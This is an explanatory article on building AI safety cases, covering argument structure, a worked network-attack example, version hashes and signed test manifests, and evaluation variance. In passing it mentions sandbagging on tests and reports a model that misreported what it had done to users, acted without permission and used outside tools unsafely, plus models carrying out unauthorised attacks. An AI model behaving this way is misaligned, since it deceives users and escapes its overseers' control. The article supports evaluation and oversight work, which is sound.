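# Reproducibility and Documentation in AI Safety Cases: What They Can and Cannot Establish

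## What is an AI safety case, and how is one built?

A safety case is an argument, set out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, railways, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades, usually to inform a decision, such as whether a regulator should grant a licence. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models available.

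Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests of the model. Anyone who relies on those tests needs to know which model the developer tested, how they tested it, and whether others would get the same result by running the same test. Version control, evaluations that outsiders can rerun, and documentation supply that information. They do not establish whether the test measured the danger or whether the developer's list of dangers was complete. What these practices can establish depends on how the safety case's argument is structured.

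### Definition and origins

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) takes the definition above from the UK Ministry of Defence and divides it into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. A safety case is about an outcome, so it is not enough for a developer to show that it followed every recommended testing procedure. The developer must also explain why following those procedures makes the system safe enough. The author of the safety case bears the burden of proof, so the system is considered unsafe until the argument persuades the reader otherwise.

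Several developers already publish a safety framework, a company-wide policy that lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do when a model acquires them. A safety case concerns a single system. A developer can use the framework's thresholds in a safety case, but must then justify them and show that the system falls below them.

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the government's research body for advanced AI, describe a safety case as having three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Researchers at the University of York, which has a long record in conventional safety engineering, ask for more. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use an older wording under which the case must be "compelling,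 comprehensible and valid", and they insist that work on it start when development starts and continue until the system is retired. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, likewise covers the whole system.

Feakins and colleagues object that the AI literature mostly describes a safety case written at the end, in which a developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that firing birds at the propellers is one step among many. This is a fair description of good practice, but it applies only partly to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. No engineer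 decides, for example, how good a language model will be at finding flaws in software. A model's design history is therefore a much poorer guide to its behaviour than an engine's, so its safety case has to rely more on tests.

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. It spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after a series of industrial accidents, when critics argued that complying with fixed design rules gave companies too little reason to look for dangers themselves. It later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

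Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and Google DeepMind has published one about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and offered first guidelines. These cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Anthropic's current policy centres instead on a Risk Report every three to six months. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, each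 report is to set out threat models, evidence, mitigations and an analysis of the risk, which is most of the material needed for a safety case.

These documents would probably not fully satisfy an engineer from another industry. Researchers at the UK institute wrote that nobody could yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, because nobody knew how to argue robustly that one is safe. OpenAI's use of the word "aspirational" suggests that this had not changed much by late 2026. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers do not give customers safety cases for the models they sell, although a robot maker that builds on such a model could use the model's safety case in its own.

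### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish three main kinds of argument:

- An inability argument holds that the system lacks the capability needed to cause the harm, even with no safeguards around it.
- A safeguards argument, which they call a control argument, holds that the system cannot cause the harm given the safeguards in place.
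- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but will consistently behave well.

Their template uses inability, which they consider the simplest and best understood of these arguments. It is also the one that weakens as models become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, so OpenAI could hardly argue afterward that the models involved were unable to attack a network. An inability argument is still a good way to learn how safety cases work because it has so few parts.

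### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a model, M, and wants its engineers to use it as a coding agent that reads, writes and runs programs on the company's machines. Management worries that M might break into a computer network on its own. This example, including its numbers, is invented.

- **Claim C0:** M, as used for internal coding, cannot complete a network attack without human help.
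- **Evidence E1:** M finished a simulated attack in 0 of 60 runs.
- **Assumption A1:** elicitation, the effort the testers made to bring out the most M can do, drew out its full ability.
- **Assumption A2:** the simulation resembles real networks.
- **Assumption A3:** the tested set-up is the one in use.
- **Assumption A4:** no other route to serious harm matters.

E1 is about what M did in a simulator. It takes three inferences to get from that to C0, which is about what M can do on the engineers' machines.

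1. M failed in all 60 runs. If the testers drew out everything M can do (A1), then M cannot complete the simulated attack.
2. If the simulation resembles real networks (A2), then M, in the tested set-up, cannot complete an attack on a real network.
3. If the tested set-up is the one the engineers use (A3), then M, as used for internal coding, cannot complete a network attack without human help. That is C0.

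These steps don't use A4, because C0 doesn't depend on what else M might do, such as insert a hidden flaw into the company's products. A4 matters when management infers from C0 that M is safe enough to use for internal coding, which is the conclusion it cares about. Even if C0 is true, letting the engineers use M could be a mistake.

C0 is the top-level claim, which everything else in this small case supports. The intermediate conclusions in steps 1 and 2 are sub-claims. A claim must be a statement that is true or false, and Goemans and colleagues observe that claims near the top of a case tend to be too broad to prove directly. The person writing the case therefore breaks them down until each one is specific enough to check against a piece of evidence. For example, "M cannot attack a network" is too broad, but a reader can confirm "M failed 60 runs of this simulation" from a log file.

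Safety engineers use the word "argument" narrowly, to mean a step like these. Goemans and colleagues mostly use two types, substitution and decomposition. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as a simulated network in place of a real one. Steps 2 and 3 are substitutions. Decomposition splits a claim into parts and needs a guarantee that the parts cover the whole. The move from C0 to "safe enough to use" is a decomposition with only one part, which is why it needs something as broad as A4.

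Evidence can be almost anything that bears on a claim, including test scores, expert opinion, mathematical proofs, development logs and outside reviews. Context specifies who uses M, with which tools and permissions, and for how long. For example, the illustrative case in Buhl, Sett and colleagues' paper describes a model open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant monitoring for misuse. It also allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

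The same illustrative case sets the limit for "safe enough" at a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number because, they argue, nobody can reliably check a frontier model against one. Their approach seems better. Sixty runs in a simulator cannot show that a probability lies below one in ten million, and putting such a precise figure at the top of the case would make the evidence look more rigorous than it is.

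An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without showing it to be true. A1 to A4 are assumptions only because the company has not argued for them. If it had skilled human attackers try the simulation and compared their results with the same people's performance on real networks, A2 would become a claim supported by evidence. Authors can rarely do this for every assumption, and some are much safer to leave unsupported than others. The template from Goemans and colleagues leaves several without evidence. One is that conventional and novel cyberattacks together make up all cyberattacks, which is true by definition. Another is that careless elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways in which a test can understate a model's ability. This second assumption could be false, but the diagram presents both in the same way.

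A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, "The testers gave M no web browser, but the engineers' version has one" is a defeater for A3, while "Tests can be wrong" is too general to count. For A1, a defeater might be that M recognised the test and failed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues add another defeater, that a company eager to release a model has a motive to choose tasks the model does badly at. A careful author writes defeaters into the case and answers them there.

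### Where the claims and assumptions come from

The invented company could have picked a test other than a simulated attack, and in a real safety case the author must explain the choice. Goemans and colleagues work through such an explanation for a related worry, that people will use a model to carry out cyberattacks.

They begin with the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For conventional attacks, the developer writes down a set of risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One of theirs is a technically minded person without security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer need test only the easiest of these scenarios, they suggest, since a model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. (That inference is shakier for AI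 than for people. Language models fail at some things people find easy and manage others that people find hard.)

The developer next chooses proxy tasks, which are tests it can run and whose results should reflect the real ability. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer then sets a score that would be cause for alarm, ideally after watching people at different skill levels attempt the same tasks. Finally, it decides how to run the test, for example by having a volunteer work through the tasks with the model's help or by having the model act alone as an agent.

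Most of the assumptions in the invented example have a counterpart along this route. A2 corresponds to the claim that the proxy tasks are adequate. A1 corresponds to a group of claims about elicitation. The most demanding standard for these requires testers to vary the prompts, add tools and supporting software, and train the model further on examples of success until more effort no longer improves its performance. A4 corresponds to a claim near the top of the template, that the developer has identified every major area of risk and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, for this claim. The template has no separate claim for A3. It notes that a real case should say more about how the developer will deploy the model, but otherwise assumes that the system tested is the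 system in use.

### Two notations

Authors usually present a safety case as both text and a diagram. The two common notations for the diagram are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). CAE has the three elements in its name. GSN has six kinds of block (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications) and two kinds of connecting line. The table shows how each notation would represent the invented example.

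| Part of the example | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Claim | Goal |
| "M cannot complete the simulated attack" | Sub-claim | Sub-goal |
| The step from the simulation to real networks | Argument | Strategy |
| A2, on which that step relies | Side-claim attached to the argument | Assumption |
| E1 | Evidence | Solution |
| "Internal coding": the users, tools and permissions | Part of the wording of the claim | Context |
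| The reason for using this simulation | Part of the wording of the argument | Justification |
| "M may have failed on purpose" | Defeater, which Goemans and colleagues add to the basic three | No block among the six |

The choice between Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) matters little. Goemans and colleagues prefer CAE because newcomers find it easier to read, while GSN records context and assumptions separately, so a reviewer can find them quickly.

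Leaving out the middle layer does far more damage. Feakins and colleagues found an example of this in the template itself, where the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of a monitoring programme, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. All of these concern what the developer would do once a new kind of attack appeared. An argument connecting them to the claim would have to explain why the response would come in time, and Goemans and colleagues themselves list the possibility of a late response as a defeater. The invented example would have the same flaw if its author drew E1 directly beneath C0, because the diagram would no longer show A1, A2 and A3.

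### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a test

A reviewer who doubts E1 may ask somebody to run the test again, which can mean any of three things.

- To *repeat* the test, the company's own team runs it again with the same set-up.
- To *reproduce* it, a different team reruns it with the original code, data and settings.
- To *replicate* it, a different team tests the same claim with a test it has built itself, for instance with its own simulated network and its own attack.

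These words have no settled meaning across the sciences. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, now uses them roughly as given here, but until 2020 it used them with the meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate" swapped. In a 2019 report, the US National Academies call a result reproducible if the same data and code yield it again, and replicable if separate studies, each with its own data, reach consistent results.

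The same AI test can be classified differently under the two schemes. Suppose an outside team takes the company's code and settings and puts M through another 60 runs. The ACM would call this reproduction, because a different team used the same set-up. Under the National Academies' wording it looks more like replication, since the 60 new runs are new data, and reproduction would mean recalculating the score from the company's stored transcripts. A developer who writes that outsiders "reproduced" a result could therefore mean that they spent an afternoon recalculating the score or several weeks running new tests.

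### Valid arguments, sound arguments and valid measurements

"Valid" causes similar trouble, because logicians and people who design tests use it for different things.

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can have false premises, but a sound argument is valid and has true premises. If the testers were careless and M is a far better hacker than they discovered, then A1 is false and the argument for C0 is unsound, though still valid.

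Strictly speaking, the example is not quite valid either. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred would fail 60 attempts in a row a little more than half the time, so a score of 0 out of 60 does not entail that M *cannot* complete the attack, even if the test is flawless. The company could weaken C0 to say that M would succeed rarely if at all, or it could attach a degree of confidence to each claim. Goemans and colleagues concede that the claims in their template are all-or-nothing and suggest that further work explore probabilities.

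Validity means something different for a test than for an argument. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is said to measure. Suppose the simulated network was mistakenly built with no exploitable flaw. M would score 0 out of 60, as would the best human attacker in the world, every time anyone reran the test with the same code. The result would be reproducible, but we would learn nothing about M from it. In the safety case, this failure would make premise A2 false, although the argument would still be logically valid.

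Barrett and colleagues ask that the argument in a safety case be "logically valid, sound and indefeasible". "Indefeasible", a term from the theory of knowledge, is the most demanding of the three requirements. It means that no defeater remains, that is, nothing that would overturn the conclusion if it came to light. An author can check an argument's form by examining the argument alone, but to show that it is indefeasible, they would have to search for doubts that nobody has raised yet, with no obvious point at which to stop.

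## How do version records tie the evidence to the system in use?

Assumption A3 in the invented example is that the company's engineers use the same set-up that the company tested. Version records are more useful for checking A3 than the other three assumptions, because the company controls both set-ups and can inspect them. Comparing them requires an exact description of each, and the name "M" is too vague.

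### What makes up a tested system

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved states of the model's weights, and the company's staff may call several of them M. A checkpoint can act only through a harness, the software that gives M its prompts and tools, manages its memory and stops it at a limit. The table lists what the company has to specify to identify which system scored 0 out of 60. Prompts and tools are part of the harness, but they need their own entries because teams change them so often.

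| Item | In the example | How the company can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | M's weights, with the configuration files that go with them | A hash of each file and one for the whole list |
| System prompt | The standing instructions M receives before any task | A hash of the text file |
| Harness | The program that passes M's commands to the machine and returns the output | A commit identifier |
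| Tools | A command line, a file editor, perhaps a browser, and M's permissions | A commit identifier for the code, a hash of the permissions file |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness M's answers have and how long they may run | A hash of a settings file |
| Safeguards | Monitors and filters that can block M | A commit identifier, plus a hash of the weights if the monitor is itself a model |
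| Grader | The program or model that decides whether a run succeeded | As for safeguards |
| Test set | The simulated network and the task instructions | A hash of the archive |
| Software environment | The operating system, libraries and drivers | A hash of the container image, a packaged copy of the software |

The grader and the test set have no counterpart on the engineers' machines. They matter to E1, the test result, but not to A3. The other seven items exist both in the test and in use, and A3 is strictly true only if all seven match.

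The company's argument doesn't need a match that strict. C0 says that M *cannot* complete an attack, so the company should test M with the safeguards off. If it then switches on a monitor for the engineers, that difference only makes an attack harder. Adding a web browser or a longer time limit, however, could make an attack easier. The company can therefore replace A3 with a list of every difference and a reason why each one could not add to M's abilities.

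### Fixing each item

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with `2cf24dba`, while the hash of "Hello" begins with `185f8db3`. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people who compute the same hash can conclude that they have the same file.

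Software such as the harness consists of many files that change daily. Most teams store it in Git, a version-control program, and save its state from time to time as a commit. Git works out the commit's identifier in three steps:

1. It hashes the contents of each file.
2. It lists the files in each folder with their hashes, and hashes the list. A folder inside another folder appears in the outer folder's list in the same way.
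3. It writes a short record with the hash of the top folder, the identifier of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message, and hashes that record.

A change to one character in one file alters every hash above it, including the identifier. Since each commit contains the identifier of the one before, the latest identifier also fixes the whole history. (Git's default hash function, SHA-1, is an old one for which researchers produced two colliding files in 2017, so a cautious company will add a SHA-256 hash of the harness.)

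Model weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes across many files, which Git handles badly. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, addresses this problem. The developer hashes each file separately, so that many processors can share the work, and hashes the very largest files in portions. The developer then puts the hashes into a list with a fixed format and can hash that list to get a single "root hash" for the entire model. The paper advises against signing each file separately, because files from different versions could then be combined, such as this month's weights and last month's configuration.

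Sampling settings are only a few numbers, so a tester might type them in at the start of a run and forget them. Saving them in a file and hashing the file is safer. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for tracing software back to its source, similarly recommends moving settings into files that the record already covers.

A record should never rely on a name that somebody can reassign. In one of SLSA's examples, a user asks a build service to build the branch `main`, meaning whatever the team saved there most recently. The record includes both that request and the identifier of the commit that `main` referred to at the time. Model names can also be reassigned, so if the evaluation script requests `M-latest` from a server, the log needs to include the hash of the checkpoint the server used.

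The company cannot hash some parts of its system. If it uses another firm's model as its grader, it can record the model's name, the date and every prompt, but it cannot inspect the weights. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that such models can change without notice, so the company cannot count on freezing the configuration it approved. A browser tool raises a similar difficulty because the company can freeze the browser's code but not the pages it loads.

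### Linking the items in a signed record

A provenance record describes where an artefact came from, what produced it and what people have done to it since. The company needs one that ties the score to all nine items.

The open-source project in-toto has a suitable format. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with a subject, which names one or more artefacts and gives their hashes, and a predicate, which holds whatever the signer asserts about them. One in-toto predicate is for test results, with fields for the result, the configuration and the tests that passed or failed. SLSA's predicate is for software builds, and adds the build platform and the start and finish times.

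A simplified manifest for the test of M might combine elements of both. The hashes here are invented and shortened, and a real record would give full hashes.

```json
{
  "subject": {"name": "M, checkpoint 48000", "sha256": "9f2c..."},
  "predicateType": "test-result",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "attack completed in 0 of 60 runs",
    "configuration": {
      "system_prompt": {"file": "coding-agent.txt", "sha256": "41be..."},
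      "harness":       {"repository": "agent-harness", "gitCommit": "7c1d..."},
      "tools":         {"file": "tools-no-browser.json", "sha256": "e05a..."},
      "sampling":      {"file": "sampling.json", "sha256": "b3f8..."},
      "safeguards":    {"file": "all-off.json", "sha256": "06d4..."},
      "grader":        {"repository": "attack-grader", "gitCommit": "2ea9..."},
      "test_set":      {"file": "network-sim-3.tar", "sha256": "c77d..."},
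      "environment":   {"image": "eval-runner", "sha256": "5d10..."}
    },
    "transcripts": {"file": "runs-01-to-60.tar", "sha256": "a8e3..."},
    "platform": "internal-evaluation-service",
    "startedOn": "2026-09-14T08:00:00Z",
    "finishedOn": "2026-09-15T02:10:00Z"
  }
}
```

A digital signature then protects the manifest, in four steps:

1. The evaluation platform computes the hashes, fills in the manifest and signs it with a private key that only the platform holds.
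2. A reader checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the manifest since.
3. The reader decides whether to trust the holder of the key.
4. The reader hashes the files that they have in front of them and compares the results with the manifest.

To test A3, the reader takes the files for the last step from the engineers' machines. Suppose the hash of the tools file doesn't match. The reader opens both versions and finds that the engineers' M has a web browser, which the tested M lacked. This is the defeater for A3 from the worked example, and the company now has to test M with the browser or remove it.

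The company can also automate the check. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model immediately before it loads into memory, and lets each organisation set a policy on what may run. Under a strict policy, the engineers' server would not start any combination of files the company had not approved. For everything the company can hash, A3 would then rest on an enforced rule rather than on memory of how the test was set up. This seems to me the most valuable use of version records in a safety case.

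If the company signs M only when it hands M to the engineers, the signature does not protect against an insider who altered the weights between training and handover. The Coalition therefore asks for one signature at the end of training and another at publication.

Companies already sign model files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a model's weights, configuration and datasets. The chip-maker NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with such a signature since March 2025. Signed records of tests are less developed. The paper listed custom fields, which could hold test results, as future work, so a company that wanted a manifest like the one above would have had to build it from parts.

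### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that two files contain the same bytes. This is strong evidence for A3, but the engineers' M could still behave differently from the tested one. To save memory, server software can round the weights to fewer digits as it loads them, so the weights in use differ from those in the matching file. It can also cut off long inputs or give M less computing time per answer. Even an unchanged set-up can give different answers from one run to the next.

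The manifest may also be incomplete. SLSA requires a full list of the settings a user can control only at its highest build level, and even there the list of other inputs is "best effort". If a setting is missing from the manifest, it has no hash to compare, so comparing hashes will not reveal a change to it.

A signature also does not make a statement true. The Coalition for Secure AI gives its signed claims the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". A reader who trusts A can believe the claim, and can stop trusting A if the claim proves false. SLSA likewise relies on the platform and the people who run it being honest, and does not cover an organisation that sets out to deceive. In the example, the company owns the platform, so it could run M 300 times, keep 60 failures and sign a manifest in which every hash is correct. A reviewer who suspects this needs access to the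 platform's full logs or, where the material is confidential, some cryptographic proof of what ran.

Finally, a matching hash does not show that the test was sensible. The simulated network in the earlier example had no exploitable flaw, but its hash would still match on every machine. The Coalition says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

### Two tested models that were not the released ones

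In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a set of reasoning puzzles, to test its model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. The following April, OpenAI released a model called o3 and confirmed that it was not the one ARC Prize had tested. The released o3 scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at medium.

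ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the released o3 and the preview. The released version was a different model, had less computing available per question, and accepted images, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and other products. It had not trained that version directly on the puzzles, but had included 75 percent of the puzzle dataset in the preview's training. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed to the lower scores. ARC Prize could not compare the two models at full strength because the released o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles at its high setting before failing or timing out.

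Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI hid the change, and the preview's scores were correct for the preview, but a reader who quoted 87.5 percent as the released model's score was badly wrong. The released model was weaker on puzzles, so an inability argument about puzzles based on the preview would have been conservative. However, the preview was text-only, so testing it gave no evidence of what the released model could do with a screenshot. A safety case that treated the two as the same system would have missed this.

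The second mismatch came from LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta entered a model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed it was the Maverick model Meta had just released to the public. LMArena then said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised to please human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* noted that the entry wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. On LMArena, the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according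 to AiNews.

Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not state that the score did not apply to the model people could download. The record of the tested system was accurate, but nobody had connected it to the released one. If Meta had published a root hash for its entry, anyone with the public weights could have discovered the difference in minutes.

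Both cases involved leaderboards rather than safety tests, so the main harm was confusion. They came to light largely because anyone could test the released models. If a company uses a model only internally, as in the example of M, outsiders have no second set of scores to compare with the first.

### Which claims does a change reopen?

Suppose the company has checked A3 and approved M. The approval will soon be out of date, because developers often retrain models, rewrite prompts and add tools. Ignoring these changes would be reckless, but the company can avoid wasting effort on redoing the whole safety case each time if it has linked each claim to its evidence and each piece of evidence to a manifest. It can then follow the links from the item that changed up to the claims that depend on it.

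An engineer reading the transcripts might notice two runs in which M broke into the target machine and copied the secret file but did not report this in its final message. The grader marked both runs as failures because it checked only final messages. The team would then correct the grader, and the corrected version would get a new commit identifier.

The old identifier appears in the manifest behind E1. E1 supports the sub-claim that M cannot complete the simulated attack, and that sub-claim supports C0. Nothing else depends on the grader, so A2 and A3 still stand. M hasn't changed either, and the company kept the transcripts, so it can check them against the hash in the manifest and regrade them without any new runs. The score becomes 2 out of 60, and the argument for C0 fails. If A2 is right that the simulation resembles real networks, the result is now evidence against C0. Had the score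 stayed at 0, the company would only have needed to issue a new manifest.

Regrading works here because the grader acted after the runs ended. A grader that stops a run as soon as it detects success affects the transcript, so the team would have to run M again.

A change of checkpoint requires far more rechecking. Suppose the company trains M for another week on programming tasks and gives the engineers the result. E1 is still true of the old checkpoint, but nobody uses that checkpoint any more, and A3 is false. The old transcripts don't help because the new checkpoint didn't produce them. The team can reuse its simulated network, grader and harness for another 60 runs, and most of its reasons for believing A2 still hold because A2 concerns the simulator. It cannot simply reuse its reasons for believing A1, because the prompts that brought out the most in the old checkpoint may not suit the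 new one. The testers must therefore repeat their elicitation work too. The team must also recheck A4, because the extra week of training could have taught M something harmful that is unrelated to network attacks.

A hash doesn't show how much a change matters, because a week of training and a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt both produce an entirely new hash. The company has to decide, preferably in advance, which changes need a full retest and which need only a quick check.

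A more serious limitation is that the links miss changes that alter no file. If somebody publishes a much better way of prompting models to attack networks, A1 becomes doubtful even though every hash in the manifest still matches. The company would have to learn of such a change some other way.

### Updating a case and letting it lapse

In 2024, Cârlan and others proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers revise throughout a system's life. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the proposal uses Checkable Safety Arguments to tie claims to live measurements called Safety Performance Indicators. A management system then partly automates the developer's revisions to the case, which Cârlan and others demonstrate on a template for cyber risk. For M, one indicator might be how often each week M tries to reach a machine outside its permissions. If the number rises above a limit, the management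 system flags C0 for review, even if no file has changed.

Lee and colleagues' 2026 framework includes a pattern for the same problem. The pattern's top-level claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support this claim: a formal procedure for making changes, a comparison showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version, indicators that stay within limits set beforehand, and a log showing that someone approved the revised case. All the evidence must be dated and linked to earlier versions.

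Most of this is sensible, but the comparison with the previous version is too lenient for dangerous abilities. Suppose the old checkpoint completed the attack in 0 of 60 runs and the new one completes it in 5 of 60. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a probability of about 0.057 for a gap at least this large if both checkpoints are equally able. The decline in safety is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the update passes, even though the company claimed that M *cannot* complete the attack and the new checkpoint did so five times. With fewer runs, a dangerous update is even more likely to pass.

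Lee and colleagues give a better rule in another pattern in the same paper, for systems that lack a clear right answer. They ask the developer to show, with a stated degree of confidence, that the new system is worse by no more than a set margin. Too few runs then count against the developer. The system could still decline slowly, because ten updates could each be slightly worse than the last and all fall within the margin. To prevent that, the developer should compare every version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

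A safety case can also state in advance when it stops applying, as the illustrative case by Buhl, Sett and colleagues does with its one-year allowance. For M, the company might write that its approval lapses when any of the following happens:

- a hash on the engineers' machines differs from the approved manifest, unless the change is on a short list of harmless ones;
- six months have passed since the test;
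- M tries to reach a machine outside its permissions more than twice in a week;
- anyone, inside or outside the company, gets a clearly better result from M on a comparable task.

Only the first condition is about version records. The second guards against unnoticed changes, and the other two guard against changes that don't alter the files.

The company also has to say what happens after a lapse, or the engineers will keep using M while the review continues. Reverting to the last approved version is the obvious choice. OpenAI's September guidelines on training include the ability to pause and roll back, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's outline. Rolling back safely depends on the manifest, because if the company restores the old checkpoint but leaves the new harness and browser in place, it has created a combination that nobody has tested.

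### Why approval does not pass to a successor

A new version of an approved model needs its own safety evidence. Lee and colleagues give an example of an argument that an updated language model is safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the update meets or exceeds their safety benchmarks. They also warn that arguments from similarity weaken as systems diverge. The record of the earlier versions is a reason to expect good results from the new one, but nearly all the evidence for its safety has to come from the new benchmark scores, which apply only to the dangers that the benchmarks cover.

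OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety evidence from one model may not apply to a closely related one. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September the company said that it had shelved the release because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

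Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other respects, becoming more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said that it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The improvement and the regression may therefore have had a common cause, although OpenAI was still planning to investigate. If so, a developer who checked only whether the new version did its job better would have missed that the improvement was also a warning sign.

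This account comes from OpenAI, which ran the tests and made the decision. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an outside body, the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. The two sets of tests measured different things, but in both, a newer model behaved worse than an older one from the same company.

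OpenAI hopes to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. Those models will have different weights, so the failed test results will not apply to them, just as GPT-6 Astra's approval did not apply to GPT-6.1. OpenAI's testers can still use the failures to decide where to look first.

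## What does it take to repeat an AI evaluation and get the same result?

Suppose the company gives an outside team every file in the manifest for E1, the test in which M finished the simulated attack in 0 of 60 runs. The team confirms that the hashes match and runs the test 60 more times, and M succeeds twice. Somebody may have made a mistake, or both teams may have run the test properly and got different results by chance. To tell which, they need to know how much a score varies when nothing has gone wrong.

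### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. If an agent draws a different word early in a second run, it may open a different file, and after that the two runs have little in common.

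In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between attempts, using 60,000 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for a model to fix. Most published scores come from a single attempt at each problem. The pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they counted. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the server always picks the most likely token. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

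The remedy is to run the test more times and report the uncertainty. If a share *p* of *n* independent runs succeed, the standard error of the pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 30 successes in 60 runs, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 37 to 63 percent. Halving its width takes four times as many runs.

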